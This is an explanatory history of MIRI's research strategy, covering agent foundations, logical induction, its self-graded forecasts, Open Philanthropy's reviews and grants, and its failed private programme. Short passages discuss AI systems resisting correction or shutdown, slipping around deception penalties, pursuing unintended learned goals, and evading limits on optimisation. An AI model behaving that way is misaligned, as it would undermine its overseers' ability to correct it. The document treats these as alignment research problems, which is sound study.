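# MIRI's changes of research strategy from 2018 to 2024 and what they say about agent foundations

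## What is MIRI, and what was its theoretical research meant to achieve?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the danger that AI systems smarter than people could escape human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its best-known technical work is agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions and think about itself. MIRI hoped this theory would help with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Agent foundations became MIRI's main work in 2013. Between 2017 and 2024 the institute started and then abandoned another research programme, put policy and public communication ahead of research, and parted with its theory team. People in the field still disagree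 about what those decisions imply for the theory.

### From acceleration to mathematics

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem, an early name for alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012, it worked mostly on building communities and fields of study around threats to human survival. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught courses in clear thinking.

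The institute gave up most of these activities within a few months. Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations, as MIRI (2013) explained when announcing the new name. The courses moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) also cut back on outreach and prioritised what it called "Friendly AI math research".

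MIRI based this choice on a distinction between philosophy problems, which nobody can yet state precisely, and math problems, which are precise enough for a mathematician to start on at once. Its example of a philosophy problem was how to extrapolate human values. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophy problems into math problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done for information and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done for rational choice. The choice was also practical, because few people could do good strategic research on AI risk, whereas any mathematician with the right background could work on a well-posed problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. One MIRI participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) gave the further reason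 that nobody else was going to make the technical progress.

MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimates that the institute produced about as much public Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined. It was still a very small organization, with three people on its research team in 2015.

### The problems in the 2014 agenda

In December 2014, MIRI published its first research agenda, written by two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), listed six supporting papers, one for each problem area.

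Their case for theory starts from the limits of testing. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The experimenters would never have seen this solution if they had run the algorithm on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A system smarter than its makers could find many more solutions like this, so its makers need to understand why it should behave well, in addition to testing it.

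*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Suppose a box contains an elaborate Rube Goldberg machine that takes a ball dropped in at the top and sends it out of one of two holes at the bottom. Someone could know exactly which machine is in the box but not have worked out where the ball will come out. Ordinary probability theory can describe uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but not this kind, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. An AI faces the same kind of uncertainty when it predicts what a piece of software will do or how a plan will turn out.

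*Decision theory.* To choose well, an agent has to compare what would happen under each action open to it. But a deterministic program will take only one of those actions, and it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection. But the copy will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint defection, and cooperation is better. A sound theory has to respect this logical link between the moves, and nobody could say in general what counts as such a link. For example, the opponent might run the same algorithm in another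 programming language, or match the agent's choice only 98% of the time.

*Trust in successors.* An AI might rewrite itself or build a more capable AI, and its makers would want safety to survive the change. The question of when it does is called tiling. A parent agent cannot check every action of its successor in advance, because a successor it could fully predict would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. If both agents act only on what they can prove from the same axioms, the parent needs to use those axioms to prove that whatever they prove is true. Results by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that no consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can prove this about itself. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares had partial solutions for toy models.

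A corrigible AI lets its makers correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Agents are not corrigible by default, because almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it. Soares and Fallenstein thought the obvious fixes were inadequate. For instance, an agent penalised for deception still has a reason to resist its makers, so it will look for ways to do so that fall just outside the definition of "deception". They wanted a way of reasoning that gives the agent no reason to resist, and they began with a toy case, an agent with an off-switch.

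The agenda also covered how an AI could learn human values and how it could model a world that contains it. Soares illustrated the second problem in a 2015 MIRI post, *MIRI's Approach*, with a computer the size of Jupiter whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Even with that much computing power, nobody could write the program. The best available theory tests every possible program as a hypothesis about the computer's observations, but it treats each hypothesis as a black box. The computer would have to look inside its model of the world to find the carbon atoms, and keep finding them after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares said that MIRI chose its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler.

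In July 2016 MIRI added a second research agenda, on systems that learn from data. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the institute planned to spend about half of its research time on this agenda. To tell the two apart, MIRI renamed the older one "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests".

By 2018 MIRI described its older problems together as problems of embedded agency. A program that plays Go is separate from the board. It sees the whole position, acts only by making moves, and never has to consider itself as part of the game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Because it is smaller than that world, it can't work everything out, so it faces logical uncertainty. Because no sharp line separates it from its surroundings, it may meet copies or predictors of itself, as in the prisoner's dilemma. To change itself safely, it has to reason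 about itself. The new framing also added a problem, the risk that parts of an agent end up working against each other.

### Deconfusion

MIRI called the goal of its theoretical research "deconfusion". Soares, writing for MIRI in November 2018, defined it roughly as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides of the equation. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had developed, which takes far less effort than developing them.

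He thought that people were still as confused about alignment as mathematicians were about infinity in 1700. He himself would have to be careful not to talk nonsense if asked to say exactly what it means to "aim" a powerful optimiser at a task.

Yudkowsky made the same point in a story, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which MIRI published. It takes place in a world where people build flying machines and hope to reach the Moon, but don't have calculus or Newton's mechanics. The public worries about malevolent spirits in the sky. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at where the Moon appears in the sky may not arrive there. Her colleagues need to learn how things move under gravity before they can usefully discuss steering or fuel. The story illustrates Yudkowsky's view, but it isn't evidence that AI is in a comparable state. It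 gives no reason to doubt that engineers can find out how to align AI by building it and correcting their mistakes.

### Logical induction, an example of a result

The result MIRI cited most often in this context is logical induction, which a MIRI team led by Scott Garrabrant published in September 2016. It addresses the problem of the box and the ball. The abstract, reproduced on MIRI's research page *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, describes a computable algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves those probabilities over time.

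The idea comes from a stock market. Each logical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's beliefs are the prices, so if P<sub>n</sub>(φ) = 50%, anyone may buy or sell that share for 50 cents on day n. Very roughly, the reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time (that is, reasonably efficient) trading strategy that risks only a limited sum can earn unlimited profit from these prices.

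This condition has many consequences. Suppose that every sentence in an easily generated series is true, but each takes an enormous computation to prove. If the prices stayed well below $1, a trader who noticed the pattern could buy every share in the series and make unlimited profit. The criterion rules this out, so the prices must rise towards $1, often long before the reasoner could prove the sentences. Where there is no pattern to find, the prices settle at the right frequency, which is about 10% for the claim that some remote digit of pi is a 7. The reasoner also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

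The criterion concerns only the long run. A trader may still win a finite amount, so it does not guarantee that the prices are sensible on any particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Soares granted in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not "running around using logical induction", but said they were not supposed to. He valued the change in what people could write down. A few years earlier, nobody had a theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now there was one. He called the paper an "artifact" of that progress, and said that MIRI still did not fully understand the subject.

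That is a coherent reason to value a theorem, though it gives outsiders little to check. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, wrote in the same 2018 post that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

### What success would have looked like

MIRI never promised that its theorems would yield a safe design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In 2018 it said that the point of its theoretical problems "isn't that solutions directly tell us how to build well-aligned AGI systems". Soares had already written for MIRI in 2015 that the purpose of a formal understanding "is not to run the resulting algorithms". The version of MIRI's agenda published under its later title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, also allowed for a theory "too idealized to be directly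 implemented".

MIRI modelled all of them on Shannon's work on chess. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. No machine can do that, but the search trees in his description became the basic tools of practical chess programs. MIRI wanted to supply similar tools for alignment. Its goal was a principled account of how to build powerful optimisers that people can direct, clear enough to hand over to AI developers before they built AGI. Soares compared such an account with the modern understanding of calculus, although most of his colleagues did not expect anything so compact.

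This hope could fail in two ways even if every theorem was correct. First, the theory could come too late. By Soares's own count, forty-six years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, and by 2018 he was writing that haste was essential. Second, the theory might not apply to the machines that were actually built. Soares had claimed in 2015 that the insights would be useful whatever architecture the first intelligent machines had. The agenda more cautiously said that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but that making no preparations at all was a larger risk.

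### MIRI's moves from 2017 to 2024

- **2017:** MIRI starts a second, software-heavy line of research (the 2017 programme) alongside agent foundations.
- **November 2018:** MIRI describes the 2017 programme in public and announces that it will keep most new results internal by default.
- **December 2020:** MIRI reports that the 2017 programme has "largely failed"; work on agent foundations continues.
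- **Late 2021:** Yudkowsky writes that the situation looks "incredibly grim" and that he sees no way out through hard work alone.
- **April 2022:** Yudkowsky publishes the post known as "Death with Dignity".
- **2023:** MIRI begins to shift its effort towards policy and public communication.
- **January 2024:** MIRI announces that these will probably take priority over research.
- **Later in 2024:** MIRI and its agent foundations team part ways.

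## How did MIRI and its main funder grade the theory while it was public?

MIRI graded its theoretical research area by area for the years 2015 to 2018 and listed the grades beside forecasts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed some of the same work. MIRI gave its work on logical uncertainty top marks for 2015 and 2016, while most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found the papers they read unimpressive. In 2017 Open Philanthropy set out to pay for about half of MIRI's budget.

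### MIRI's forecasts and grades

MIRI's scale runs from 1 to 5, where 1 is "limited" progress, 2 is "weak-to-modest", 3 is "modest", 4 is "modest-to-strong" and 5 is "sizable". MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explained that the grade depends on the largest result of the year, so ten modest results still earn only a 3. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, made the forecasts for 2015 to 2017, and Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, made them for 2018. They also did the grading, and nobody outside MIRI took part.

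Until 2017 there were five areas. One covered logical uncertainty and naturalised induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. Another was decision theory. A third was Vingean reflection, which concerns how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself and includes most of the work on tiling. A fourth was error tolerance, which covers designs that stay safe despite their makers' mistakes, and so includes corrigibility. The fifth was value specification, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

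In 2018, Garrabrant renamed the first of these areas "embedded world-models", merged the last three into "robust delegation", and added "subsystem alignment" (keeping the parts of an AI from working against each other) and a category for everything else. The table combines the figures in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* with the final grades in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). Each cell gives the forecast and then the grade.

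| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction (2018: embedded world-models) | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | merged |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | merged |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | merged |
| Robust delegation (the three areas above) | – | – | – | 2 → 1 |
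| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |

Progress on Vingean reflection exceeded MIRI's forecast by the widest margin. MIRI had seen no major advance there since late 2012 and planned to give it less attention in 2016. Then Garrabrant's team developed logical induction for a different problem, and it turned out to solve several open tiling problems as well, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) again reported "significant progress on the tiling problem". Outsiders may not have been able to check that grade, because the scale also counted results that nobody had written up. Soares's paper on tiling was still "forthcoming" in November 2018, when MIRI (2018) launched its fundraiser, and in May 2019.

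Work on logical uncertainty also went better than expected in 2015. The researchers found that they could divide the problem into respecting known logical relations, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1, and learning from patterns, as with the digits of pi. They had an algorithm for each part, but the two seemed incompatible. Logical induction did both at once and received the 5 for 2016.

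Progress on error tolerance lagged, and in its review of 2015 MIRI suggested that corrigibility might be harder than it had thought, or might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty. In its second research agenda, on systems that learn from data, MIRI then made error tolerance and value specification much higher priorities for 2016, but progress on both still fell short. MIRI attributed this partly to the work being preliminary and partly to the time its researchers had spent writing papers, which Soares counted among the institute's main mistakes of the year. Progress on error tolerance beat the forecast in 2017, but only after Soares had lowered the forecast to 1.

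The forecasts deserve less weight than the table might suggest. Soares didn't write down his expectations for 2015 until 2016, when he also estimated the progress made in 2015. He made the 2016 forecasts privately, and MIRI (2016) published them in August, in a post that also promised "a sizable new logical uncertainty result". An outsider therefore can't treat the correct forecast of a 5 for logical uncertainty as evidence of foresight. The 2017 forecasts were the first that MIRI published early in the year.

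MIRI also acknowledged that its new headings made the 2016 forecast for robust delegation look more accurate than it was. The forecast was a 3 and the result was a 4, but Soares had expected little from Vingean reflection and more from the other two areas under that heading, and the opposite happened. MIRI said this should count as several failed predictions, and it printed the figures under the old headings as well.

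In 2018 no research area beat its forecast and three fell short. Secrecy may explain this as much as the research does. The grades left out work that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, and there was more of this work than Garrabrant had predicted. He also counted one result, which he thought worth a 2, toward the previous year because his colleagues had produced it then. MIRI described the published results as "interesting (though not groundbreaking)" and warned readers not to treat the grades as a measure of its overall progress. In the same review, dated 31 May 2019, MIRI stopped making forecasts, starting with 2019, because it could not predict how much of its work it would disclose.

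### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

Open Philanthropy had trouble judging MIRI's research because few people clearly had the background to do so. It therefore asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous eighteen months and received five papers or results. The selection favoured newer staff because Open Philanthropy had requested this. It wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

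Four of the five items dealt with logical uncertainty. "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" presented the separate algorithms for the two halves of the problem. "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft that took another approach, and logical induction was a result MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", was about how a reasoning system can trust another one like itself.

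Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers on AI: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the four papers. The academics came from a group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Logical induction had no outside review, because MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential at the time. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. At the end, the advisers and staff spent a day comparing their impressions.

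The paper on HOL, a logic used for computer-checked proofs, had the warmest reception. To get around the Löbian obstacle, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a chain of systems in which each can trust the next. The chain's length depends on the strength of the starting assumption. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One adviser thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped.

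"Inductive Coherence" received worse reviews. One professor noted that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time, far too long for any real use, and that a person who had to stop it early would probably have no way to tell how close its answer was to the final one. An adviser objected on safety grounds that the paper guarantees only that the probabilities become reasonable eventually, so a system could meet the standard and still be certain of something false when it has to act. The adviser preferred research on faults in existing systems, such as a fix for the tendency of Q-learning, a common method of training AI by reward, to overestimate how good a situation is.

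Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on the agenda. The reviewers as a group found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The HOL paper was the clear exception, and opinions of "Optimal Predictors" were mixed. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

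It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Some thought a version of the research could still be valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

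Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it mainly because of its doubts about the research. It still made a grant because its own assessment might be wrong, few other funders would support such unusual work, and MIRI's newer agenda might turn out better. It also credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early and bringing new people into the field. Part of the money was in recognition of the time that senior MIRI staff had spent on the review. The grant is therefore little evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of the theorems.

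### MIRI's reply

MIRI (2016) published its response on the day it announced the grant. Soares called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. His main objection concerned the two papers on logical uncertainty, which the reviewers thought were unimportant and part of a research direction unlikely to be productive. The papers had led directly to logical induction, which he considered much more significant. He wrote that if the reviewers could not foresee this, either MIRI had explained itself badly or nobody could have judged the importance of the results from the papers alone.

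In a longer reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither paper was compelling by itself. One reviewer had found gaps in the main proof of "Asymptotic Convergence". Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor supplied the missing steps. He did not concede the objection about running time, arguing that even a very slow algorithm was progress because earlier theories of ideal learning cannot run on any computer and still do not explain how to predict mathematical facts.

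He also answered the adviser who expected AI to rely on rules of thumb. He argued that a rule of thumb approximates some ideal method, and that if the ideal fails when a system reasons about itself, the approximation will probably fail too. This is a reason to study the ideal case, but it assumes that practical systems approximate the kind of ideal MIRI was looking for.

Before the reviews began, Soares had told Open Philanthropy that the chance of an outside reviewer calling a paper "good" was 20% for "Inductive Coherence", 8% for "Asymptotic Convergence", 25% for "Optimal Predictors" and 10% for the HOL paper. He was broadly right that the reception would be lukewarm, but the HOL paper did much better than he expected. He had also meant the first two papers to count as a single result. The five papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed did not include the one he thought most likely to impress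 outsiders, which was on a problem in game theory.

MIRI expected that reviewers without time for much longer discussions would be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the negative reviews are only weak evidence against the work, but outsiders also had to rely largely on MIRI's own judgment. In comments that Soares attached to his reply, Yudkowsky said he expected the techniques that finally made AI safe to have very simple cores, which a reviewer might dismiss as something anyone could have thought of. He saw complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". Open Philanthropy, however, had asked its outside reviewers how hard the results would be for someone else to obtain.

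### The larger grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, and said it would then need a stronger case for the research, good results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. But in October 2017, before the two years were up, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the previous rate and by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, as MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) noted.

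The change was largely due to a machine learning researcher's review of logical induction. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes it as a "very positive review" but does not name the researcher, who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

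The review supports Soares's claim that the earlier papers were leading to something worthwhile. Logical induction was the result that the outside academics had not been able to read in 2016, and an expert with no evident stake in it thought highly of it. But Open Philanthropy would not normally have made such a grant because of one review, and its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical about the value of MIRI's research. It had become more confident, however, that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a very large benefit while expecting the work to produce little of value. Open Philanthropy saw much the same advantages and drawbacks when it added $2.65 million in 2019.

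### What the grades could measure

MIRI's grades measure how far each year's best result advanced a question MIRI had chosen, but not how much of the question remained. Logical uncertainty could have received its two 5s in a row whether it was nearly solved or still mostly unsolved. The grades also cannot be added up, since MIRI noted that three "limited" scores do not make a "modest" one.

The grades also depend on effort. Value specification earned a 1 in 2015, when MIRI was giving it little attention, so that grade is almost no evidence of how hard the problem is. The 1 for error tolerance in 2016 is more informative, because MIRI had made the area a priority. In the years when MIRI graded them separately, these two areas, which deal most directly with keeping an AI safe, never scored above a 2. Every 4 and 5 went to work on how an idealised agent should reason and when it can trust another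 agent's reasoning.

MIRI answered that an understanding of reasoning had to come first, and the unexpected progress in Vingean reflection gives this some support. A tool built for logical uncertainty solved problems that MIRI had been about to set aside, and MIRI took this as evidence that logical uncertainty is central to several puzzles about intelligence. The inference is fair, and the low forecast makes it more persuasive. However, both problems belong to the same agenda and concern the same kind of idealised agent. The fact that a method for one also worked on the other shows that the theory is coherent, but not that it would help make a neural network safe.

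Open Philanthropy tried to judge relevance separately from progress. The distinction mattered for the HOL paper, which one adviser admired but doubted would be useful. Judging relevance meant predicting what future AI would be like. Soares suspected that he and the advisers disagreed about how hard alignment would be if people did not understand the reasoning of the first smarter-than-human systems, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He did not think they disagreed about how likely people were to have that understanding by default. Even a theorem that MIRI rated 5 could leave both disputed questions open.

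## What was the programme described in 2018, and why did MIRI call it a failure in 2020?

In 2017 MIRI began a programme to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train today's neural networks through many small adjustments that each reduce a measured error. MIRI wanted the first powerful AI to be a kind that people could understand from the start. The programme became MIRI's largest research effort, but by December 2020 Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it. MIRI kept the technical work private, so almost everything outsiders know about it comes from MIRI's own progress reports.

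### Why MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent

In April 2017, MIRI reported that its senior staff now thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected. Talent and money were moving into AI research. Within a few months, and without any large conceptual advance, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best. MIRI's researchers still thought it quite possible that AGI would not exist by 2035, but on average they were less confident of this than before. They planned to spend part of the year on new safety research, which MIRI called "very preliminary and exploratory".

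*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (December 2017) gives the reasoning behind the new work. It works backwards from a good long-run future to what somebody would have to do now. To make the first AGI safe, its developers would need to know which problem each part of the system was working on and how the parts interacted. Designers of secure software aim for something similar, so that they can explain simply why their program has no unforeseen weaknesses. MIRI expected that for most kinds of AGI, developers could not reach this standard later without delays of several years, so they would have to choose an understandable design early. MIRI hoped its research would help them find one.

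Gradient descent does not produce designs of this kind. A programmer who writes a chess program can say what each routine is for, but gradient descent sets millions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody decides what any one of them should do. In November 2018, MIRI wrote that even if researchers made current systems much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

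MIRI also worried that a trained system would end up with goals its developers had not chosen. Soares's example was evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes. People ended up wanting things that were only correlated with spreading genes in the past, so they enjoy ice cream and video games and use birth control. An AI trained to do one thing might likewise learn to pursue another that was correlated with it during training. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, developed this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which MIRI (2019) counted among its major publications of the year.

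Evolution shows that a process can select hard for one target and produce a mind that pursues others, but not how large the mismatch would be in an AI. Evolution had no model of what it was doing, whereas developers can examine a system's behaviour and retrain it if they dislike what they see. MIRI would reply that developers can't correct a goal they can't see. Much of its case against gradient descent therefore depends on trained networks being hard to understand, and would weaken if people learned to read what they are doing.

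### What the programme consisted of

The most ambitious of the three themes that MIRI listed in 2018 was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Optimisation here means searching for whatever does best by some standard. MIRI wanted a method that would work on as wide a range of tasks as gradient descent, for some of the same reasons, but that people could understand and direct. It acknowledged that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but thought its own had a chance.

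MIRI was not trying to match machine learning on speed or ease of use, and said its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. But developers in a race would have little reason to choose a slower method, even if it was more transparent. MIRI's 2017 strategy had assumed that a responsible project would need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety, and MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all of the strategy's conditions. It had also acknowledged that AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems if it came soon. Shorter timelines therefore made the research more urgent, but also made it less likely that a new foundation would be ready in time.

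MIRI also tried to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition", meaning that someone looking at the mechanism could see what thinking it was doing. It ruled out achieving this by writing the reasoning out by hand as symbols and rules, as much early AI research did. It also did not want to ignore the kind of processing found in neural networks, where individual numbers need not have meanings of their own.

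The remaining theme was experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had previously put into a computational environment. MIRI didn't list these problems, but it said the work as a whole might help determine whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimisation goes on inside an optimiser. Such a limit might stop a system from searching too hard for ways to reach its goal. It would be of little use if, for example, the system could get round it by writing another program to do the searching.

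MIRI used the software to test ideas. In November 2019, Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also interviewed candidates for its engineering jobs, wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that the private research involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and "implementing things related to the math". The aim was still deconfusion, as in agent foundations. MIRI admitted that for the time being, people would have to judge the results mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

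### Why the work was in Haskell, and why engineers could help

Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares arrived at the ideas separately. Fallenstein had started on a predecessor of the work in about 2015, when her colleagues did not know whether her intuitions would lead anywhere.

The approaches all used high-level theoretical abstractions to reason about the systems MIRI was building. MIRI therefore wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language in which programmers build software largely out of mathematical functions. Every expression in Haskell has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of words", and the compiler rejects a program whose types do not fit together. Type theory is the mathematics behind such systems. In its richer forms, a type can express a theorem, and a program of that type counts as a proof of it. When MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, it connected this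 way of working with its view of alignment (MIRI 2018). It expected the main obstacle for future engineers to be that the building blocks of AI "just aren't sufficiently transparent".

Soares told prospective applicants that they would know clearly how their work was going, for instance by whether their code compiled or whether they had proved a result. These checks would catch many mistakes, but MIRI could not use them to find out whether the theory it was implementing was the right one for making AI safe.

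Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician who shared its taste in problems. Soares now thought that MIRI understood the research area well enough to be less strict about taste, and that good engineers could turn their work into research progress. In 2017 MIRI had particularly wanted engineers with machine learning experience. By November 2018 it was looking for people at the level of a strong Google programmer and said they didn't need a machine learning background, a doctorate or research experience. It also had more money because donations had surged in 2017.

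MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. Shlegeris later said he had expected to hire about ten engineers in the year from November 2018, but that MIRI had hired about five. He had come to think the work needed stronger engineers than he first assumed. The abstractions in the code made people who understood them more productive, but hindered those who found them hard to learn. MIRI also had little management, so engineers had to decide for themselves what was worth doing. The programme could still absorb more people than agent foundations, for which MIRI was hiring much more slowly, but it could not absorb them as easily as Soares had hoped.

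### The confidence of 2018 and the missing tiling paper

Soares wrote in November 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually lead to ways of attacking every basic alignment problem, meaning everything needed to align an AGI that performs limited tasks. He thought it "very possible" that with the right staff MIRI could resolve enough of its confusion before anyone built AGI.

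He was encouraged by the research's progress. New lines of inquiry kept opening up, and the next steps seemed to follow from the work more readily than they had in agent foundations. Ideas that had looked unrelated turned out to be connected. As an example, he said he had "stumbled across" a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which is about trusting a successor, while concentrating on the new research.

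Soares said that a paper describing the result would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In its fundraiser that month, MIRI listed several recent results from agent foundations and called them "relatively small" beside two forthcoming papers, Soares's on tiling and the one that became *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Hubinger and his co-authors published the second in 2019. Soares's paper was still forthcoming in May 2019, when MIRI warned readers not to confuse it with a separate result by Sam Eisenstat, another of its researchers, on tiling for agents with logical uncertainty. MIRI's list of major publications that December did not include Soares's paper.

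There is no sign the paper ever appeared. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists older posts by Soares but not this result. In *Seeking Collaborators*, from November 2024, Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, was still looking for people to help prove tiling theorems. His search doesn't show that Soares was mistaken, because Soares claimed to have solved only the original version of the problem and Demski was working on tiling for new decision theories. But the solution was the one specific result MIRI had offered in support of the programme, and without the paper nobody outside MIRI could check it.

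### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

MIRI's spending more than tripled while the programme ran. The table shows the totals alongside MIRI's descriptions of the research in the same years.

| Year | MIRI's total spending | MIRI's description of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | "very preliminary and exploratory" |
| 2018 | just over $3.75 million | "steady and significant" progress, but much slower than MIRI would have liked |
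| 2019 | around $6 million | "steady progress", but disappointing results |
| 2020 | slightly above $7.4 million | "largely failed" |

MIRI spent about $19 million over the four years, but this covers the whole institute, including agent foundations. At the 2017 rate it would have spent a little over $8 million, so growth accounts for roughly $11 million. MIRI had grown largely for the programme, which it thought would benefit much more from a larger team than its older research did. But part of the increase went on a new office, recruitment workshops that also served other organisations and, in 2020, moving staff out of Berkeley during the COVID-19 pandemic.

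In its review of 2018, MIRI attributed the slow pace partly to "the usual difficulties associated with software development". It had added three research staff since the end of 2017. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth, due to start in February, would bring the research team to 20. It planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

Soares's report on the programme that month was more mixed. He felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would get stuck, work on the problem for hours and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. For example, they might notice that order theory, the mathematics of how things rank above or below one another, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Such realisations would simplify their framework and help them think a little better about a problem that mattered to them.

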